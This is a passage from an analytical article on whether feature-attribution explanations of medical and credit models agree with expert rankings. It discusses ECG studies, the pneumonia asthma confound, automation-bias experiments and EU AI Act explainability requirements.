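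The rules don't rank the features, so the researchers couldn't calculate a rank correlation and scored the top five places instead. A feature from the rules earned five points in first place, four in second and so on down to one in fifth. The score is the percentage of the 15 available points that these features earned.

All 20 rankings put the PR interval first for AV block. The table gives the scores for the other two conditions alongside the average score for a random ordering. The last row also counts the 28 features that correlate strongly with those in the rules.

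| Condition | Random order | SHAP | LIME | Permutation | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bundle branch block | 6 | 67–81 | 28–82 | 10–52 | 87 |
| Left bundle branch block | 12 | 15–33 | 2–45 | 0–33 | 33 |
| Left, with correlated features | 36 | 71–94 | 61–92 | 0–60 | 100 |

Mehari and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME generally agree well with the cardiologists' features. This overstates LIME's agreement, since it scored only 28 for one model and 38 for another on right bundle branch block. Such scores also can't measure how faithful an explanation is to the model. The chi-squared test scored higher than every SHAP and LIME ranking for right bundle branch block, even though it measures how strongly each feature is related to the diagnosis and doesn't involve a model.

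Permutation importance may have described the models correctly despite its low scores. Most of the models were 98% to 100% accurate on the bundle branch blocks, and many features carried overlapping information, so the models may not have depended on any single feature. Shuffling one feature may then not have reduced accuracy, leaving most features tied at zero. For left bundle branch block, all four permutation rankings put the same uninformative feature in 56th place in every run, which would make sense if the software left ties in column order. The scores may therefore partly reflect how the software broke ties.

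#### The T-wave result

The rules for left bundle branch block don't mention the T wave. But its shape in lead I was among the top five features in 12 of the 20 rankings, and its shape in lead V6 was among them in 10. Only the duration of the QRS complex was in the top five more often, in 17 rankings. In lead I, 99% of healthy people had a single upright T wave, while 96% of patients had one that was inverted or began with a downward part.

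There are several possible explanations:

- The rules may be incomplete. Left bundle branch block changes how the heart muscle recovers as well as how it activates, so it affects the T wave too. Mehari and colleagues point out that textbooks may list enough signs for a diagnosis and not every change. A cardiologist who has already seen a wide QRS complex doesn't need the T wave.
- The attributions may give the T wave credit for information that the models get from the QRS complex, because its shape in lead I has a correlation of −0.82 with QRS duration.
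- The task may have been too easy. The models only had to tell patients with one condition from healthy people, so almost any clear abnormality would do. Other heart conditions can also invert the T wave, so a model that relied on it might fail on a real ward.

A feature's importance ranking can depend heavily on the task. In a follow-up study, *Multi-Class ECG Feature Importance Rankings*, Aston, Mehari and colleagues (2022) used 500 records from each of the three conditions and 500 normal ones, and ranked features by their importance for distinguishing each group from the other three. The five features that most often ranked highly for left bundle branch block were all different from the previous five. QRS duration probably dropped out because both bundle branch blocks lengthen the QRS complex. The height of the T wave in lead V1 and the slope of the ST segment, the stretch between the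 QRS complex and the T wave, replaced the shape of the T wave.

The task changed, but Aston and colleagues also didn't put the features on a common scale. Mehari and colleagues think this is why the PR interval came 33rd instead of first in a deep neural network's SHAP ranking for AV block. Even so, a feature can be important for telling patients from healthy people and much less important for telling two heart conditions apart, so neither ordering has to be a mistake.

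Researchers could narrow down the reasons for the T-wave result by testing whether the models detect left bundle branch block in the few patients who have it with upright T waves, and whether they falsely detect it in people whose T waves are inverted for another reason.

#### A bias that looks like expertise

A bias in the attribution methods can also cause agreement or disagreement. That is unlikely to explain the T-wave result, because Mehari and colleagues used very different methods, some of which don't involve a model. But Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, found a clear bias in several methods for explaining neural networks that take raw ECG signals as input.

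The researchers trained one network for each of four conditions and explained its outputs with 13 methods. They used medical guidelines to mark the part of the heartbeat that doctors should inspect for each condition, and cardiologists checked the markings. They then measured coverage, the share of each method's positive attributions that fell in the marked part. The table compares two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network's layers.

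| Method | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 4.6% | 97.0% |
| LRP-ε/SIGN | 63.8% | 87.0% |
| Random attributions | 38.1% | 31.9% |

LRP-ε gives more weight to the tall parts of the signal, and its attributions had an average Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the signal's height. This bias helps it for right bundle branch block, where the marked part is the tall QRS complex, but not for ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle), where the marked part is the nearly flat ST segment. A team that checked LRP-ε only on right bundle branch block could therefore mistake the bias for medical knowledge. The SIGN version reduces the bias by using only the sign of each input value.

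An average can hide a method's poor result on one condition. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, ranked sixth by average coverage across the four conditions but second to last by its worst result. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore prefer to judge each method by its worst result, which is sensible if a hospital will use the same method for all four conditions.

The gap between 4.6% and 63.8% must come from the methods, as Gumpfer and colleagues argue, because the network is the same. But the gap doesn't show which method is more faithful, since the two may measure different things. They acknowledge that high coverage doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and that if all the methods highlighted a part outside the guidelines, they couldn't tell whether the model had learned a shortcut or the methods shared a bias. Their recommendation of the SIGN versions for clinical use is therefore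 based on plausibility, tested with one kind of network and one dataset.

### Whether the right order means the right use

A model can rank features correctly and predict accurately for new patients but still use an important feature in the wrong way, because the test data may contain the same misleading pattern as the training data.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer died than in the general population. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit could have sent home people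 who badly needed care.

The project's neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers considered them too risky to use. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they didn't know what similar problems the networks might contain. Pregnant women, for example, might also have had a low death rate because they received more intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could change the asthma weight.

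Caruana and colleagues later analyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients using a model whose effects doctors could inspect as graphs. The model was the most accurate of the five they compared, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons.

#### Losing the direction

Sorting features by the size of their attributions hides this error. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the project. They would therefore probably rank it high. Suppose the attributions for one patient with asthma are as follows.

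| Feature | Expert rank | Direction according to experts | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | Raises risk | +9 |
| Asthma | 2 | Raises risk | −7 |
| Breathing rate | 3 | Raises risk | +5 |
| Heart rate | 4 | Raises risk | +2 |

Ranking the attributions by absolute value gives a tau of 1 with the experts' ranking, although the model treats asthma as protective. Ranking them by signed value would put asthma last and lower tau to 0.33, but it would also lower tau for a model that correctly treats an important feature as protective.

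It is better to ask the experts for each feature's direction as well as its importance, and to report agreement on both. Here, the model matches the experts' order perfectly but has only three of the four directions right. The attributions already include direction. For example, *Combining ECG Foundation Model and XGBoost to Predict In-Hospital Malignant Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) presents a bar chart that ranks features by global importance and a second plot that adds direction.

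Whether a direction is wrong depends on how people will use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to guide treatment. An insurer wants to know what is likely to happen to patients under their usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

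#### Features that don't mean what their names suggest

A model can also give the right feature the right rank for a reason the experts wouldn't expect. In the pneumonia data, a heart rate of 0 meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal. 91% of patients had a 0, and no values fell between 40 and 120. Similarly, a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, often meant that the patient hadn't had the test. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors don't usually order the test for people who seem healthy. A doctor and the model might agree that the test matters, but the model would partly be using an earlier doctor's judgment about who needed it.

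A model can rank the PR interval first for first-degree AV block, as the diagnostic rules do, and still apply a different threshold. Cardiologists diagnose the condition when the PR interval exceeds 200 milliseconds. But the software that Mehari and colleagues used measured 200 milliseconds or less in 236 of the 796 patients with this diagnosis, and the best cutoff for its measurements was 184 milliseconds.

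#### Interactions and subgroups

Two models can have identical global attributions and still predict different risks for the same patient. Suppose half of all patients have a fever and half have low blood pressure, independently of each other. Model A adds 10 percentage points of risk for each sign. Model B adds 20 points if a patient has both signs and nothing otherwise. The mean absolute Shapley attribution is 5 points for each sign in both models, so any panel's ranking has the same tau with both. But a patient with low blood pressure and no fever gets 10 extra points from model A and none from model B. If low blood pressure is dangerous on its own, model B could miss that patient.

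Caruana and colleagues' model shows some of these effects because it includes terms for ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, and doctors can inspect each term as a heat map. Global attributions for a random forest or a neural network don't separate such effects unless researchers look for them.

Averages can also hide a model's failure on a small group. Suppose pregnant women make up 5% of patients, and low blood pressure has an average absolute attribution of 0 points for them and 10 for everyone else. The overall average is 9.5, so the rank of low blood pressure would probably stay the same. Calculating the attributions and tau separately for important groups can reveal the failure, if researchers know which groups to check.

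### Agreement as a screen

Agreement can be high or low whether or not the model is sound. The table gives an example of each combination. The T-wave example assumes that the textbook rules are incomplete.

| | Sound model | Unsound model |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | The PR interval ranks first for AV block, as in the rules | Asthma ranks as high as doctors expect, but lowers the predicted risk |
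| **Low agreement** | The T wave ranks high because left bundle branch block really changes it | The number of vital-sign readings ranks first because staff check worrying patients more often |

A model's behaviour and the plausibility of its explanations can also change independently. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines ways of using explanations to guide training, in a controlled setting where the model can use a shortcut. The model's behaviour could improve without its explanations becoming more plausible, and its explanations could become more plausible without the model relying less on the shortcut.

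Agreement is still useful as a quick screen. In an invented example, 20 of 100 models are unsound, and tau is low for nine of them and for 24 of the 80 sound models. A low tau then raises the probability that a model is unsound from 20% to 27%, and a high tau lowers it to 16%. In a case like this, a low tau could justify examining the model more closely, but not rejecting it.

The comparison is usually most useful for showing which features the model and the experts rank differently. Even one such feature can reveal *data leakage*, where the training data contain information about the outcome that the model won't have, or shouldn't rely on, in real use. CLOUT's high risk scores for patients prescribed a scopolamine patch, which is used to treat dying patients, are a similar warning sign.

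In a long list, tau alone can easily miss such a feature. If the experts rank a feature last out of 41 and the model ranks it first, but the lists otherwise agree, tau is still 0.90. Researchers should list the features with the largest differences in rank, whatever the value of tau. For each one, they can check when staff record it, whether it is available at the time of the prediction, and how the model performs without it. The screen can't find a leak if the attributions miss it or if the researchers left the suspicious feature off the experts' list.

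Agreement seems less useful for spotting individual wrong predictions. For 12 of the 16 methods that Jin and colleagues tested, a computed plausibility score differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions. But the two sets of scores overlapped too much for a doctor to rely on them as a warning.

#### Why tables of data are easier to screen than images

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023) defend feature attributions for tables of patient data in *Semantic Match*. They argue that critics have generalised from a problem with images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney shape can't know whether the network has recognised a kidney. In a table, a feature such as systolic blood pressure already has a clear meaning. They call this a *semantic match* between the explanation and a human concept. A doctor can then ask whether a high risk score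 makes sense given the importance of blood pressure, or whether the reading is just an effect of the patient's medication.

This is a good argument for screening tables of data, because an expert can object to a named feature more easily than to a patch of pixels. Cinà was affiliated with Pacmed, whose intensive-care software displays such attributions, but the argument doesn't depend on that product. He and his colleagues accept that a semantic match doesn't help if the explanation is unfaithful.

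They are too confident, however, that a feature's name makes its meaning clear. A doctor who sees "heart rate" high on the pneumonia model's list would naturally think of a pulse, but the column contained a zero for 91% of patients. During the screening, researchers should therefore show the experts how each feature's values are distributed and what a zero or a blank means.

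## What an agreement score says about trust in high-risk settings

A model that passes this screen still has to work well for the people who use it. In high-risk settings such as medicine, credit or policing, a wrong decision can seriously harm someone. Researchers sometimes treat agreement with experts as a way to build trust. Brankovic and colleagues, for example, consider checking whether explanations conform to clinical knowledge to be critical for building trust. But "trust" can mean what users believe about a system, whether the system deserves that belief, or what users do with its advice.

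### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

| | Meaning | What researchers can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Users believe that the system will do its job | Answers to questionnaires, bets on the system's predictions |
| Trustworthiness | The system is good enough to deserve that belief | Accuracy on new patients, overall and in important subgroups; tests of faithfulness |
| Appropriate reliance | Users follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong | Decisions before and after users see the advice |

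Stumpf, Teso and Daly point out in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, that reliance can indicate trust but doesn't imply it. A nurse may follow an alarm she distrusts because hospital policy requires it. Trust also predicts reliance only weakly. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI advice, found a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated trust and how often they followed the advice, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in reliance.

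Relying more on an AI system doesn't always improve decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compares people's first answers with their answers after an AI system suggested a different one. Participants who had used AI before switched to the suggestion less often than the others, both when it was wrong (32.3% against 40.2%) and when it was right and their own answer was wrong (47.1% against 51.0%). At these rates, on a task with only two possible answers, the less experienced group would do better only if the AI were right in more than about 67% of disagreements.

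Researchers calculate tau from a model's ranking and an expert's, without data on users, decisions or patient outcomes, so it doesn't measure any of these. Suppose a programming error reverses every predicted risk, so that a patient who should get 10% gets 90%. Tau stays the same because the ranking uses only the sizes of the attributions and not their signs, but a hospital that followed the model would send its healthiest patients to intensive care.

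### Why clinicians look for agreement

Clinicians say they want to compare a model's reasons with their own. Brankovic and colleagues, citing research by Tonekaboni and others, write that clinicians need to know which features drive a prediction, especially when they disagree with it. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, participants looked for agreement with their own judgment, evidence of validation, and consistent performance before deciding whether to rely on the model. One said, "Everything fits with my own clinical judgment from what I've seen."

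A mismatch between a model's attributions and clinicians' rankings can stop clinicians from adopting the model, and an accurate model can't help patients if nobody uses it. This is a good practical reason to investigate a low tau before deployment. It is a weaker reason to want a high tau, because wanting an explanation doesn't show that it improves clinicians' decisions. The nurses and physicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* rated explanations as important both before and after seeing some, but these ratings measure only how much they value explanations.

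*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, offers some evidence of a benefit from agreement. In one study, clinicians who saw explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than clinicians who saw none. Of 57 studies, 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. The review lists alignment with clinical reasoning as one influence on this match, but it also lists the quality of explanations, confidence signals and feedback on performance, so it doesn't isolate the effect of agreement.

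Tau also depends on the exact order of the features, which may matter less to clinicians. Brankovic and colleagues note that different groups of vital signs can have the same implications for treatment because the signs are related. If a model ranks breathing rate first and a doctor ranks oxygen saturation first, either ranking may lead the doctor to check the patient's lungs.

### Using a mismatch to catch errors

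An explanation can help a doctor catch errors only if it tends to look worse when the prediction is wrong. A single tau for the whole model can't warn the doctor about a particular prediction, because it is the same for every patient. A separate tau for each patient might, but how useful it is would also depend on how well the doctor decides without the model.

Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 patients. Its explanation fits the doctor's view for 64 of the 80 correct predictions and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The doctor accepts these 76 predictions and decides the other 24 cases herself, including 16 that the model got right.

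- If the doctor is right in 18 of them, the total is 82 correct decisions, slightly better than always following the model.
- If she is right in only 14, the total is 78, and she would have done better to ignore the mismatch.

To find out which case applies, researchers need to record for each patient how closely the explanation agrees with the doctor, what the model predicted, what the doctor decided and what the outcome was. Brankovic and colleagues compared explanations with alarm triggers only for correct predictions, so their results can't show whether explanations differ when the model is wrong.

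### How agreement can mislead

A wrong prediction can come with a convincing explanation. Suppose a model greatly overestimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and the explanation lists lactate, blood pressure and breathing rate as the main factors. A doctor who would have named the same features can't tell from the list whether the risk is 20% or 60%, but she may still treat the model as a second opinion that confirms her own.

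*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes experiments in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging their content. When the model was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) in which plausible but incorrect explanations manipulated users' trust.

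Some of the evidence is positive. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, reports that explanations can raise clinicians' confidence and reduce false positives, but warns that persuasive heat maps can hide a model's failures. These sources make it credible that a familiar-looking explanation could increase trust in a wrong prediction. They don't show how the effect would differ between a tau of 0.4 and one of 0.8, because none of their findings comes from varying agreement with an expert ranking.

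One possible safeguard is to make users think before they accept advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests asking them why the advice might be wrong, and *AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that such steps reduce over-reliance.

### The fraud-review experiment

An experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, published in April 2026, tested whether explanations improve decisions. Its 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, covering card fraud, maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. For each case, participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

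The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, short written reasons and the case data. The researchers randomly varied which of eight Shapley variants produced the attributions. Each variant had its own rule for replacing unknown features. A control condition had no explanation.

The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means higher odds of a correct decision or of a higher confidence rating than with no explanation. The odds ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

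| Replacement for unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from other cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
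| Values from cases with selected model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of explanations. The highest odds ratio, 1.19, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.81 to 1.74. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, this range would mean they were right 77% to 87% of the time with one.

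The effect on confidence was clearer. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the share of "strong" ratings from 30% to about 40%. According to the abstract, explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", but the results section lists only three variants, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. Only these three remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight variants, although the other five also have odds ratios above 1.

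The variant that raised confidence most uses values from similar cases. It can give credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. Such an explanation may look sensible to an expert because it follows patterns in the data, but the experiment didn't test whether this was why confidence rose.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't directly show that explanations made people follow more wrong predictions. Across all conditions, accuracy fell steeply as the model's error grew (odds ratio 0.19), while confidence fell much less (0.80). Participants may have followed the model's mistakes, or the same cases may have been hard for both the participants and the model.

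The researchers also tested whether standard measures of explanation quality predicted participants' ratings of clarity and confidence. None of the measures, including a deletion test of faithfulness, had a positive association with either rating. Participants tended to report lower confidence when explanations concentrated the credit on a few features. A deletion test can still be useful for checking a model, but a team can't assume that an explanation with a better score will be clearer.

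The experiment didn't measure agreement with expert rankings, so it bears on tau only indirectly. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and most of the datasets weren't about fraud. Still, the experiment suggests that teams should test any score for explanations against people's decisions before using it as a substitute for those decisions. The researchers released their measurements, so a team could ask experts to rank the features in the public datasets and check whether tau predicts accuracy or confidence.

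### Clinicians who rated the same explanations

Doctors may not agree on what makes an explanation useful. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) studied ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five specialising in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each reviewed ten real COVID-19 cases, along with predictions of whether the patient needed hospital or home care.

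For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations: SHAP attributions, a small decision tree from the AraucanaXAI method, and a Bayesian network, which models how variables depend on one another. They rated from 1 to 6 how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide. Two clinicians, one from each specialty, independently rated the explanations for the same ten patients.

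The researchers compared each pair's ratings with weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement. No pair reached 0.4, the researchers' threshold for moderate agreement, with any of the three methods. The kappas are imprecise because there were only ten patients per pair, and some of the disagreement may reflect the difference in specialty. The infectious-disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their reviews, but the emergency doctors preferred it in only 44% of theirs. One emergency doctor liked the decision trees because they resembled his own mental flowcharts.

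An explanation that one panel likes may therefore not suit another department. But the clinicians rated explanations rather than ranking features by importance, so these kappas don't show how closely their feature rankings would have matched.

The clinicians also agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Over 100 reviews, that means 86 agreements. Even if the clinicians accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

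Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, but the study can't show that the explanations caused any bias, because it had no condition without explanations. Every clinician also saw the five correct predictions first, which may have built trust. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and those decisions may not always have been the best ones. Some of these patients were probably borderline cases.

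### What the rules ask for

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes the requirements that the European Union's AI Act sets for high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. Under Articles 13 and 14, providers must give instructions that cover the system's purpose, abilities and limits, how to interpret its outputs, and how people should oversee it. Article 11 requires technical documentation. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role.

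Sovrano and colleagues translate these duties into properties that an explanation method should have, and agreement with experts isn't one of them. For Articles 13 and 14, the method should include every feature that influences the output, cover the model's reasoning reasonably fully, give similar explanations for similar cases and resist manipulation.

They then rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property and combine the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. SHAP scores highest for Articles 13 and 14 at 0.84, the average of 0.88 for faithfulness and 0.80 for robustness. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised all of them. They warn that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. The ratings also apply to methods in general, so you can't tell from the 0.84 whether the attributions for a particular hospital's model are faithful.

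Requiring a high tau could work against the purpose of these rules. If a credit model relies heavily on an applicant's postcode, which loan officers rank last, a faithful explanation would rank postcode highly and so lower tau. Someone overseeing the system needs to see that reliance.

The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. It has been in force since 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that forthcoming standards will describe how providers can comply,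 and that providers who meet them will be presumed to conform. Those standards could make the requirements for explanations more specific.

In medicine, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, describe two guidelines, TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, as focusing on complete reporting and the risk of bias. They propose three further checks:

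- **Clinical coherence:** developers should reconsider a model if its explanations can't be reproduced, or if clinically implausible features dominate them without justification.
- **Stability:** developers should repeat the SHAP analysis, for example on 1,000 resampled datasets, and reject a model if its top features change rank substantially or change direction.
- **Causal plausibility:** developers should compare influential features with established medical knowledge, and reject a model that depends mainly on features with no plausible mechanism.

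The first and third checks come close to requiring agreement with experts, but neither requires a ranking or a minimum tau. The third also seems too strict for a model that only has to predict, because it could rule out useful predictors that aren't causes, such as the number of vital-sign readings.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a model that predicts *E. coli* infection in intensive-care patients. Its top SHAP features are gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium level. The model's area under the curve is 0.745, which they call modest for clinical use. A panel could agree with the whole feature list and still not know that the model's performance is modest.

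### Rewriting a deployment claim

High agreement with specialists doesn't show that a tool can be trusted. Suppose a supplier tells a hospital to trust its sepsis prediction tool because the model's ranking of 16 features has a tau of 0.7 with the pooled ranking of six specialists, who didn't see the model's list. Without ties, this tau means that the model and the panel put 85% of feature pairs in the same order, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

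With some further invented results from the same comparison, a better version would be:

"We ranked 16 features by their mean absolute SHAP attributions over 2,000 patients. This ranking put 85% of feature pairs in the same order as the pooled ranking of six specialists (tau = 0.70). Tau with individual specialists ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and the specialists' average tau with one another was 0.52. The rankings differed most on the number of vital-sign readings, which was 2nd by attribution and 14th for the specialists. We have not tested whether the attributions are faithful or whether the tool improves decisions."

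The hospital now knows that the model's ranking agrees with individual specialists' rankings about as well as those rankings agree with one another. It also knows which feature to investigate. If staff take more readings from patients they already suspect of having sepsis, the tool may add little to what they know.

The supplier would have to report the tool's accuracy for later patients, preferably at other hospitals, and check that its predicted risks match how often sepsis occurs before claiming that the tool is trustworthy. It would have to ask doctors whether they trust the tool before claiming that they do.

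Supporting a claim about reliance requires an experiment in which doctors record a decision, see the prediction with or without its explanation, and then decide again. Suppose doctors who saw explanations switched to 70% of the correct predictions they had first disagreed with and 50% of the wrong ones, compared with 60% and 30% for doctors who saw no explanations. If these disagreements were split equally between correct and wrong predictions, the explanations would have increased reliance but reduced the share of correct final decisions in these cases from 65% to 60%.

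Even this experiment would not show whether agreement with experts made the difference. To test that, researchers could show doctors the same predictions with explanations from two attribution methods that score equally well on faithfulness tests but have different taus with the panel. If doctors overruled more of the model's errors with the higher-tau method, without rejecting more of its correct predictions, the supplier would have some evidence that agreement helps.
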